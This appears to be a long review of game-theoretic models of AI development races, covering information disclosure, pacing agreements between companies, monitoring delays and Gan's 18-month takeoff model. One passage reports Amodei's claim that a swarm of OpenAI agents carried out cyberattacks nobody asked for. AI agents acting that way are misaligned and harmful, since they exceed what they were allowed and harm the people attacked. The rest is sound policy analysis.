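Decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If it is zero, both teams are equally likely to win. A team with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 69 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 4 and 80 percent of the time at 7. As decisiveness approaches infinity, the team with even the smallest lead becomes certain to win, which is the 2013 rule.

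*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the paper, suggests that an AI race would be more decisive if developers could reach transformative AI by training known kinds of model with more computing power, because a lead in resources should then be a large advantage. The race would be less decisive if they still had to find the right algorithm among many possibilities, since a weaker team might get there first by luck.

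The model has the same three cases as in 2013. When states know nothing, both choose the same safety level, which is

μ ÷ (2e × share), up to a maximum of 1.

The share is the chance that a rival's capability, adjusted for luck, falls between 0 and μ. Without luck, the share is 1, which gives the 2013 result for two developers. Luck makes a small cut in safety less likely to change who wins, which lowers the share and makes states more careful.

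When each state knows only its own capability, the paper also gives a formula. When both capabilities are public there is no such formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find the equilibria by computer. The draft's equations do show what each state is responding to, though. Its safety is

(1 − e) × the rival's safety + 1 ÷ (decisiveness × the rival's chance of winning),

again up to a maximum of 1. A state that will probably win is careful, because its own recklessness is the likeliest cause of a catastrophe. A state that will probably lose has less reason to be.

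### What rivals learn by comparing strengths

Knowing a rival's strength can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on how close the states are. Suppose that e is 0.9 and decisiveness is 7. If two states learn that they are level, both set their safety at 0.32 and the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent. If they learn that one is ahead by 1, the leader chooses full safety and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent.

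Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the second effect as rivals competing less once they discover they are far apart. But at this level of enmity, only the leader competes less. The laggard's safety is 0.27, slightly lower than in the tie, and the race is safer mainly because the laggard wins only 14 percent of the time.

The overall effect of disclosure depends on how often each situation arises. The published paper charts the risk for μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9 without listing values, but the draft gives some of them. The table combines these with results from the formula for states that know nothing and from the 2013 formulas. (The draft prints e as 0.2 beside its figures, but they fit its equations only if e is 0.9.)

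| Decisiveness | Nothing known | Own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| **7** | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| **No limit (2013 model)** | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Risk rises with decisiveness in every column of the table. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this always holds in the first two cases, unless the risk is already zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is near zero. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply at first, then declines slightly once decisiveness passes 20.

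The first column is still the safest, as in the 2013 finding, but the order of the other two depends on decisiveness. In the published chart, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below that. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut safety when the race is decisive, and much less reason when luck matters more. A state that can't see its rival's strength doesn't know whether the race is close or settled, so it adjusts more slowly.

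They conclude that the 2013 warning about openness applies only to highly decisive races. They recommend sharing information about capabilities in less decisive races, such as those in the early stages of research.

### A problem with the private-information figures

This reversal depends on the middle column, whose formula doesn't fit the game that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. In their game, states choose their safety before they know their luck. The formula treats a rival's luck as part of its capability, as if the rival knew it would be lucky and gave up some of that advantage to be safer. This makes the two performances closer than they would be in the game, and so exaggerates how much a state gains by cutting safety.

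When decisiveness is 4, the formula sets safety at 0.53 for a state with a capability of 0.72, the middle of the range. But if its rival follows the formula, the state does better with a safety of about 0.62, so the formula doesn't describe an equilibrium. Our own unpublished numerical solution of the game as stated gives a risk of about 23 percent at a decisiveness of 4 and 39 percent at 7, instead of 36 and 45.

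With this correction, private information is about eight percentage points safer than public information at both levels, so for these values of μ and e there is no longer a case for openness in less decisive races. Luck still makes the race less dangerous, and learning that a race is close still makes it more dangerous.

Secrecy is not always safer, though. Even in the 2013 model, public information is safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low enough. Research on other contests is also mixed. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), the economist Wasser found that contestants with equal average costs put in the least effort when they have no information, but found no general ranking of private and complete information. The parallel with AI races is loose, because effort in these contests burdens the contestants but endangers no one else.

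### When the loser can also cause a catastrophe

Emery and colleagues object that the 2013 model makes two extreme assumptions: that the best performer always wins, and that only the winner's safety matters. They replace the second with a weighted average of both states' safety, which would suit a gradual takeoff in which the laggard's AI is also powerful by the end of the race.

This change makes even the uninformed race dangerous. If both states' safety counts equally, enmity (e) is 0.9 and decisiveness is 7, each state's safety falls from 0.93 to 0.51, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 7 to 49 percent. A state that takes precautions still slows down just as much, but half of their effect now goes to making its rival's victory safer, and the state values a safe victory by its rival only a tenth as much as its own. Each state therefore takes fewer precautions and relies more on the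 other's.

### The race for the atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how much extra investment would help, so decisiveness was low. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Its spending on the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, reached 0.4 percent of national output by 1944.

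Safety got less attention as the work accelerated. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues remained worried until after the first test.

The United States didn't know how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb, and overestimated its progress. In 1947, *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information about Germany's weakness might therefore have made the race safer.

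The history fits the model only partly. States in the model are uncertain about their rivals but know the correct odds, whereas the Americans were mistaken. The United States also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it a strong reason to hurry even if decisiveness had not changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Learning that a rival is weak may not be enough to slow a project already under way.

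Their example of long-range missiles raises the same doubt. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the Americans had learned they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its capabilities, it might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States kept building missiles after it learned how few the Soviet Union had, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

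### When a developer chooses what to reveal

States in these models can't decide what their rivals know, but a real developer can, and it may have good reasons to publish information that also reveals its progress. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders prepare, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had built a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities.

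*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning proves only that the danger is real. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival also takes the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead, and may speed up to catch up. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

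In Ding's main example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points because defenders act on it. If the rival speeds up after a warning, that raises the chance by four points. With a moderate outside reward for reporting, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with dangerous findings publish them, compared with 28 percent of other laboratories with such findings. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, but the warnings still reduce overall risk slightly. If the reward nearly doubles, laboratories publish more warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one and overall risk rises.

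A laboratory that gets no outside reward for a warning, and gains only by preventing an accident that would also hurt the laboratory, will publish only if it expects the warning to do more good than harm. Ding also finds that a confidential channel to defenders helps. In the example with the moderate reward, adding one cuts the share of public warnings that the rival responds to from 61 to 8 percent and makes the reduction in risk more than six times as large, even though the confidential reports protect fewer people.

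These results assume that the rival still has a chance of catching up. Ding notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival instead. Public information likewise has two effects in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, depending on whether it reveals a close race or a settled one. The Mythos case doesn't show which effect is stronger. Anthropic published benchmark results along with its warning, so competitors learned about the model's abilities directly. Ding also says public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

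All of this concerns what developers know about one another's strength before they make a single choice. An agreement to slow down depends instead on knowing whether a rival has actually stopped. Secrecy that keeps evenly matched rivals from panicking could also hide a breach of the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can conceal their latest internal models.

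## Can rivals hold each other back if they can watch and respond?

During 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they would like to slow down if their rivals did too. *Racing to Ruin* makes their January statements sound stronger than they were, because its introduction merges two exchanges at the World Economic Forum. According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, Hassabis said on one panel that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Amodei replied that he would prefer that. The question about a pause went to Hassabis on another panel, and Amodei did not say he would join one.

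Amodei was more explicit in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though not stop. He argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, with much the same access as its employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the limits on speed depend on its rivals agreeing to them.

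Sam Altman had already told OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs (The News International, *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?*, 2026). He then promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators and said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for an exemption from American antitrust law so that companies could coordinate (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call to slow AI development (Murphy, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, 2026).

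In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) notes that even the AI company employees who signed a statement in July asking the US government to support tools for pacing did not ask any company to slow down yet.

None of these statements forces a company to hold back. A company that slows down needs some reason to think its rivals will follow, and the two papers by Fudenberg and Koh examine when it would have such a reason.

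### When each firm can see the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. The more advanced firm's level determines the risk of a catastrophe, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk comes only from advancing the technology, so once both firms have stopped, it disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

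A firm that advances a little further raises all its future profits by some percentage, but risks losing all of them in a catastrophe. It should therefore stop when the chance of catastrophe from advancing reaches that percentage. If another month of advancing would add 2 percent to future profits, the firm should continue if the month carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and stop if it carries a 3 percent chance.

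Suppose both firms have reached the level at which, under this rule, a firm should stop even if its rival stands still. If one stops there, the other sees it and stops too, because going on alone is no longer worth the risk. Each firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and it prefers to do so because racing on would leave it worse off even against a rival that stood still. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium takes the technology past this level. Tan's model of two states also uses backward reasoning from a rival's next move, but its states expect the rival to jump ahead rather than follow them in stopping.

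The technology always reaches at least the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

An example shows how far apart these limits can be. Suppose the firms compete for market share, and each firm's share is

exp(own level) ÷ (exp(own level) + exp(rival's level)).

This is a logit contest, in which a firm one year ahead gets a 73 percent share. A year of progress also makes a firm's technology 30 percent more valuable. A firm level with its rival gains another 50 percent a year from the increase in its share, for a total gain of 80 percent a year from advancing. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by 40 percent a year. The annual percentages are continuous rates.

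| Where development stops | Years of progress | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The point that is best for both firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| The floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| The ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

Two firms that advance together gain no market share from each other, so their best joint choice is to stop once the hazard reaches 0.3. But if one firm stopped at that point, the other would continue for another 1.3 years and end up with a 79 percent share, so neither stops there. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct for these numbers, both firms continue to the ceiling. They stop racing because they can watch and respond to each other, but by then more than three quarters of such races would have ended in catastrophe.

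This ceiling also depends on stopping to remove the danger. If technology that already exists stays dangerous, stopping only prevents the hazard from growing further. A firm should then stop when its proportional gain falls to

yearly increase in the hazard ÷ (discount rate + hazard).

With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, this cannot exceed 0.4 in the example. Each firm gains 0.8 by advancing, so neither would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms already facing a severe hazard have little future profit to protect.

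### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A firm may take time to learn that its rival has stopped. Meanwhile, it keeps advancing, which takes profit from the rival and exposes both firms to more danger. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and catastrophe is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a simpler example. A year of progress raises a firm's own profits by 50 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent. The hazard of catastrophe is a constant 1 a year, or a 63 percent chance in the first year, and the discount rate is again 10 percent. If both firms stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race until catastrophe, each gets 1.2 years' worth. A firm that stops alone gets 0.7 years' worth if its rival never notices.

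A firm that stops alone therefore risks about half a year of profit for a chance to gain almost nine years' worth. When the danger is this high, a firm would take that chance unless it expected its rival to take more than 15 years, on average, to notice. If the delay is shorter than that, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may continue past the ceiling for a while. When firms notice quickly, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

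Doubt about the rival does more damage. In the next version of the model, each firm is either rational or "crazy". A crazy firm never stops, whatever its rival does, and could represent a developer that doesn't believe in the danger. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. For the same example, the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* give these thresholds.

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Neither firm ever stops if trust is below | Neither firm stopping first is no longer stable if trust is above |
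|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| **2 years** | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| **6 months** | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| **1 month** | 5.2% | 5.2% |

With low trust, both firms race until catastrophe in every equilibrium. With high trust, a firm would gain by stopping first if its rival would stop after seeing it do so, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. With a two-year delay, a middle zone runs from 8.7 to 17.4 percent. Rational firms in this zone may both stop on an agreed day or race forever because neither will go first. Firms must talk to each other to agree on a day, which is one reason the antitrust exemption Amodei wants could matter.

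Faster detection can make it harder for rivals to stop before it makes it easier. Suppose trust is 8.3 percent. If detection takes four years, two rational firms can stop together on an agreed day. If it takes two years, they can't, and neither ever stops. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

This happens because each firm is tempted to let the agreed day pass and wait for proof that its rival has stopped. The longer the news takes, the more likely a catastrophe is to come first. If the rival really has stopped, waiting for proof is worth 4.1 years of current profit with a four-year delay and 5.5 years with a two-year delay, compared with 10 for stopping on the day. Faster news reduces the loss from waiting for proof, and if both firms wait, neither stops. But faster news also means that a rational rival will respond sooner to a firm that stops first. Once the delay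 is short enough, that sooner response makes it worth stopping without proof.

Faster detection does harm in this example only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent, so the example is a weak argument against better monitoring in general. It does suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring may achieve less than its supporters expect.

The thresholds are low because the hazard is so high. With a rival that notices immediately, a firm needs 4.7 percent trust to stop first, but it would need 13 percent if the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1. The thresholds also apply only to rational firms, so low thresholds don't mean everyone is safe. With a six-month delay and 50 percent trust, two rational firms would race forever at most 0.7 percent of the time. But there is a 75 percent chance that at least one firm is crazy and never stops, which makes catastrophe certain.

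### Slowing down without stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. This is closer to what Amodei and Altman have proposed than a permanent stop is. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, the hazard depends on how far ahead capability is, and it remains during a pause until safety research catches up.

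Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that races always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level with each other advance at the speed of safety research, and if they are slightly ahead of it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it, either immediately or after racing a little further.

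In this version of pacing, the leader gives up its lead. Amodei means something different, since he writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A firm in second place has less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it there, so Karpf's point about who is asking for restraint is relevant to the stability of an agreement as well as to motives.

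The paper's examples use abstract units of time. In one of them, if the discount rate is 10 percent a year, a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits by 6.7 percent a year, and a rival's lowers them by 3.3 percent. Safety research moves at half of full speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would reduce the payoff from racing as much as the actual hazard, which may rise over time.

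Two firms' profits grow by 3.3 percent a year if they race side by side and by half as much if they pace together, so racing together adds about 1.7 percentage points of growth. When the effective hazard is below 1.7 percent a year, both firms prefer to race, and they can't sustain pacing.

A firm whose rival will race regardless loses more by slowing down. At half speed, it gives up half of the 6.7 percent growth from its own progress, or 3.3 percentage points a year. When the effective hazard is above 3.3 percent, the firm still gains by slowing down for a while, so pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing no longer is.

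When the effective hazard is between 1.7 and 3.3 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 3 percent, pacing together is worth 12 years of current profit to each firm and racing together is worth 10.3, but neither firm can shift them both from racing to pacing by slowing down alone. The leader discussed earlier, which would slow down if its rival did too but not if the rival kept racing, is in this range.

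Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. If safety research moved at 90 percent of full speed, the two limits would fall from 1.7 and 3.3 percent to about 0.3 and 0.7 percent. But faster safety research does not guarantee pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing remains an equilibrium when the hazard is low enough, however close safety research comes to full speed.

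Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks the agreement. This works in the middle region because each firm expects a lower payoff from a permanent race than from pacing, and because racing is the best response to a rival that races. The threat does not help when the hazard is low, because firms then prefer racing to pacing.

Pacing that would have worked earlier can become impossible if firms start too late. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 3 percent a year whenever capability is ahead of safety, and two firms race for several years before they consider pacing. Because safety research moves at half the speed of capability, each year of racing takes a year of pausing to undo, and the risk continues throughout the pause. By the formulas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms would still prefer to pause after racing for up to 3.7 years, but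 beyond that they would rather race forever.

### Models that rivals can't see

AI companies often use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may see only the capability a company has already deployed. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. A company can then break a pacing agreement in secret for the length of the delay. By the time its rival responds, the company has a lead it will keep even if both race at full speed from then on.

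If the effective hazard is below the lower limit, firms can't sustain pacing, however short the delay. If it is above the upper limit, they can sustain pacing with any delay, because a secret head start isn't worth the danger of racing. Between the two limits, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

In the example with safety research at half speed, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 18 years if the hazard is 3 percent a year, 2.6 years if it is 2 percent, and three months if it is 1.7 percent, just above the lower limit. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in this version of the model, whatever the hazard and delay.

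Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by tracking internal models. This supports the first step of Amodei's plan, which he describes as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. A company that lets evaluators in makes its promise more believable. But evaluators can't make firms prefer pacing if the firms perceive too little hazard, and they provide less reassurance if some competitors refuse to admit them. Amodei also recognises that agreements with authoritarian governments are hard to verify.

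### Strength, conduct and the time to respond

In the one-shot models, learning how strong a rival is can lead developers to cut safety. In the papers by Fudenberg and Koh, developers learn instead whether a rival is still racing, and they can respond. This gives a developer a reason to hold back that it lacks in a one-shot model, because holding back can lead its rival to do the same.

An evaluator monitoring a company might confirm that it had kept to an agreed limit without publishing what its best model can do. This would not keep the company's capabilities completely secret, since rivals can infer something about its progress from a limit on speed, and an agreement that lets a follower catch up requires the companies to know who is ahead.

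A fast takeoff leaves rivals less time to watch and respond, but in *Racing to Ruin* it does not weaken the motive to stop. If progress, competition and danger all sped up tenfold in the example with constant hazard, while the discount rate stayed the same, a firm whose rival would notice immediately would need only 0.5 percent trust to stop first, down from 4.7 percent. Racing would bring so little profit before a catastrophe that almost any chance of a joint stop would be worth taking.

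A delay in learning what a rival is doing is much more dangerous in a fast takeoff. If the hazard of catastrophe is 1 a year and the delay averages one month, there is an 8 percent chance that catastrophe strikes before a racing firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the hazard is 10 a year, the chance is 45 percent, and the average delay would have to be one day to bring it down to about 3 percent. Quarterly reports might be enough for a gradual takeoff, but a fast one would require something closer to continuous access.

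Secret progress also becomes more valuable. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a developer that hid its work for the last three months would cover half the capability scale before its rivals knew it had broken an agreement. In an even ten-year takeoff, the same three months would gain it very little, and rivals would have years left to respond.

In neither paper by Fudenberg and Koh can a firm win the race outright. Profits grow with capability, and a firm that gets ahead still has a rival that can race against it, so the threat of renewed racing can deter it from breaking an agreement. If a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone detected the breach, its rivals could no longer punish it by racing, and its choice would again resemble the one in the 2013 model. Pacing agreements are therefore most likely to work if developers make them and set up the monitoring while a secret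 sprint would still be detected before it could succeed.

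## How much of the danger comes from the contest itself?

Developers that would like to slow down together have two problems. Each gains by getting ahead of the others, and each ignores the harm its haste could do to its rivals. Ending the contest would solve only the first. Gan models an 18-month takeoff and estimates how much of the hurry comes from each problem.

### How delay buys safety

In the model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. They choose once, at the start of the takeoff. Each also uses 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. At full speed, each developer uses 50 percent for capability research, and all three finish in 18 months.

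In the 2013 model, a developer speeds up by dropping precautions. In this model, safety research continues at the same rate whatever the developers do, and moving faster is dangerous because it leaves less time for that research. Every developer in the race adds to the danger, not only the winner, because a catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all.

Cutting the research share delays the finish by less than one might expect. Computing power keeps doubling regardless, and Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles its speed. The takeoff then lasts, in months,

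12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ research share in percent)).

A share of 25 percent gives 22 months, and a share of 1 percent gives about 46.

Running a model carries some danger every month, and training a stronger one adds some with each increase in capability. At full speed, each source contributes half of the total danger. Safety knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent. In a slower takeoff, developers therefore reach each level with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months there.

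Gan defines the value of a month as the net percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise if all three developers took a month longer. At full speed, the extra safety knowledge would raise that chance by 10.8 percent and the extra exposure would lower it by 2.6 percent. The net gain of a little over 8 percent would take the chance from 25 percent to about 27. Without any safety learning, delay would only add exposure, and nobody in the model would have a reason to slow down.

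### Three reasons to hurry

After a catastrophe, every developer gets nothing. Otherwise, each has a business worth 1, say, and the winner of the contest also gets a prize worth 3. On the 2013 scale, this is an enmity of 0.75, because losing safely is worth a quarter as much as winning safely. A developer's chance of the prize is

exp(−0.075 × own finishing month) ÷ the sum of the same expression for all three developers.

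The 0.075 is the contest's decisiveness. It means that each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by about 1.08.

If a developer that is level with its two rivals finishes a month later than they do, its expected payoff falls by 2.75 percent. Discounting at 3 percent a year accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that. The other 2.5 points come from the developer's lower chance of winning the prize, which drops from 33.3 to 31.7 percent and reduces its expected payoff from 2 to about 1.95.

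In return, the developer makes a catastrophe less likely. But it reduces only its own third of the danger, so it gets a third of the benefit of a joint delay. It will wait only if a month is worth at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent.

Now suppose that a common rule sets one research share for all three, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. If everyone finishes a month later, nobody's chance of winning the prize changes, but the total danger falls. The only loss is the 0.25 percent from discounting, so the rule slows the takeoff until the reduction in danger from another month is worth no more than that loss.

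The racing developer's 8.25 percent therefore has three parts.

| Reason to hurry | Percent per month |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 |
| Ignoring the harm to rivals | 0.50 |
| The contest for the prize | 7.50 |

Gan then removes or changes parts of the race and calculates how fast the developers would go.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
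|---|---|---|---|
| **Three racing developers** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest twice as decisive** | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| **Contest half as decisive** | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| **No contest** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most a year's delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

In the "no contest" case, a lottery awards the prize regardless of who finishes first. Developers then slow down almost as much as they would under a common rule. Halving decisiveness achieves nearly as much as the best common rule that delays the finish by no more than a year. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value would have the same effect, because the calculation uses only the product of the two. This gives some support to plans for sharing the winnings.

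The common rule is close to a halt, and it looks feasible in the model only because computing power never stops growing. Doubling every six months, computing power increases nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months, so 0.06 percent of the final supply is more than each developer had at the start. It seems doubtful that investors would pay for such an expansion while models barely improved. The rule also serves only the developers, ignoring customers, who might want better AI sooner, and everyone else whom a catastrophe would harm, who might want it later still.

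### A race without a decisive winner

The contest that produces this hurry is far from winner-take-all. A developer that finishes a year before two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. In an 18-month takeoff, those rivals would be only about a tenth of the way up the capability scale when the leader finished. Each would still have a 22 percent chance of the prize, whereas under the 2013 rule they would have had none as soon as they fell behind.

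Gan is considering a commercial market, where arriving first helps but customers can switch to a later model. If he is right, developers can race dangerously without expecting anyone to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A modestly better chance at a large prize is enough to make them race when each developer takes into account only a third of the safety that waiting would add.

The 55 percent figure depends, though, on Gan's assumption that the prize is worth half of the industry's value, because the calculation fixes only the product of that share and decisiveness. If the prize were worth a quarter of the industry's value, decisiveness would have to be twice as high to produce the same race, and a year's lead would give a 75 percent chance of winning.

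### Why the contest has no single share of the blame

Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the 69-point reduction that a common rule achieves. This does not by itself show that the contest causes nine tenths of the avoidable danger.

Reversing the order gives a very different answer. If developers still compete for the prize but each counts the full harm that its own research could do to the others, each waits whenever a month is worth more than 2.75 percent. They spend 3.1 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. Ending the contest after that lowers the chance to 6 percent, a drop that is only 39 percent of the original gap. Gan averages this share with the one from the first order to get 65 percent.

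The results differ because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that delays a month loses only 2.5 percent through the contest. That becomes 7.5 in the table above because the developer ignores the benefit to its two rivals. Most of the effect attributed to the contest in the table would therefore disappear if developers cared about one another's losses, even if the prize and the rules for winning it stayed the same.

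Averaging is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but nothing in the model makes 65 percent the true share. The separate results are more useful for policy. Either change alone would cut the danger by more than half, and ending the contest would cut it further.

### What the figures rest on

Gan assumes the speed of the race rather than deriving it. He supposes that racing developers spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, then chooses the decisiveness that makes this an equilibrium. The 7.5 percent is what the other two reasons leave unexplained, so if developers hurry for some further reason, such as pride or a mistaken belief that the danger is small, he attributes that to the contest too.

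The chance of catastrophe depends only moderately on how much racing developers are assumed to spend on speed. It would be 66 percent if they spent 25 percent on speed, and 79 percent if they spent 75 percent. Removing the contest first would still close 90 to 92 percent of the gap.

Gan takes the level of danger from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its August 2026 proposals for regulating American AI companies include a worked example with three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The chance falls to 40 percent when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan sets how fast safety knowledge grows by treating the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The project's figures are judgments, and the link to that pause is Gan's own assumption.

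He also repeats the analysis with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Value of a month needed before a racing developer waits | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing it after developers count harm to rivals | 39% | 20% |
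| Average | 65% | 44% |

The contest accounts for less of the danger when AI is less dangerous. With a full-speed risk of 10 percent, a month of delay is worth 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that discounting and indifference to rivals already contribute. Developers would therefore spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest. This holds when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent.

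This matters because the median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and the researchers would presumably give higher ones for that case. Still, anyone who puts the risk near 10 percent even in a full-speed takeoff cannot use this model to argue that the contest causes the hurry.

The fit also fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months. If the same total danger falls within nine months, each month at a given capability is more dangerous, and the loss from exposure while waiting a month rises from 2.6 to 6.4 percent, while the benefit from extra knowledge hardly changes. A developer whose rivals spend 50 percent would then do better by either slowing almost to a stop or spending all it could, so no level of decisiveness makes 50 percent an equilibrium.

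A contest can still make developers hurry in a race that short. When Gan keeps decisiveness at 0.075 instead of fitting it again, developers in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 77 or 79 percent. In a 36-month takeoff, they spend 33 percent and the chance is 66 percent. Shorter takeoffs make developers hurry more, but because Gan holds the full-speed danger at 75 percent for every length, these results don't show how much more dangerous a short takeoff would be in itself.

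This makes the headline figures uncertain for the fast takeoffs that worry people most. The AI Futures Project's own forecasts for this stretch of progress have medians from 9 to 18 months, and the fit fails for part of that range.

The 95 percent results are also unrealistic because they leave no computing power for customers, with the other 5 percent going to safety research. The model's developers accept this because Gan's payoffs count only what they hold at the end of the takeoff, not the revenue they earn along the way. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they would probably stop short of 95 percent.

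### More developers, or no secrets

In the 2013 model, extra developers usually add danger. Gan finds the same for a different reason, which is that each newcomer gives a developer another rival to take the prize from and another bystander whose losses it ignores.

| Developers | Value of a month needed before one waits | Capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
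| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

A lone developer would have no rival to beat and no one else's stake to ignore, so it would choose the same slow pace that a common rule would set.

These figures assume that four developers are together no more dangerous than two moving at the same speed. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, newcomers may not make the others hurry more, but the total danger still rises with each developer added, from one up to five.

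Each developer that Gan adds brings its own computing power, whereas the firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed total. Those firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, much like the states in Tan's "suicide region".

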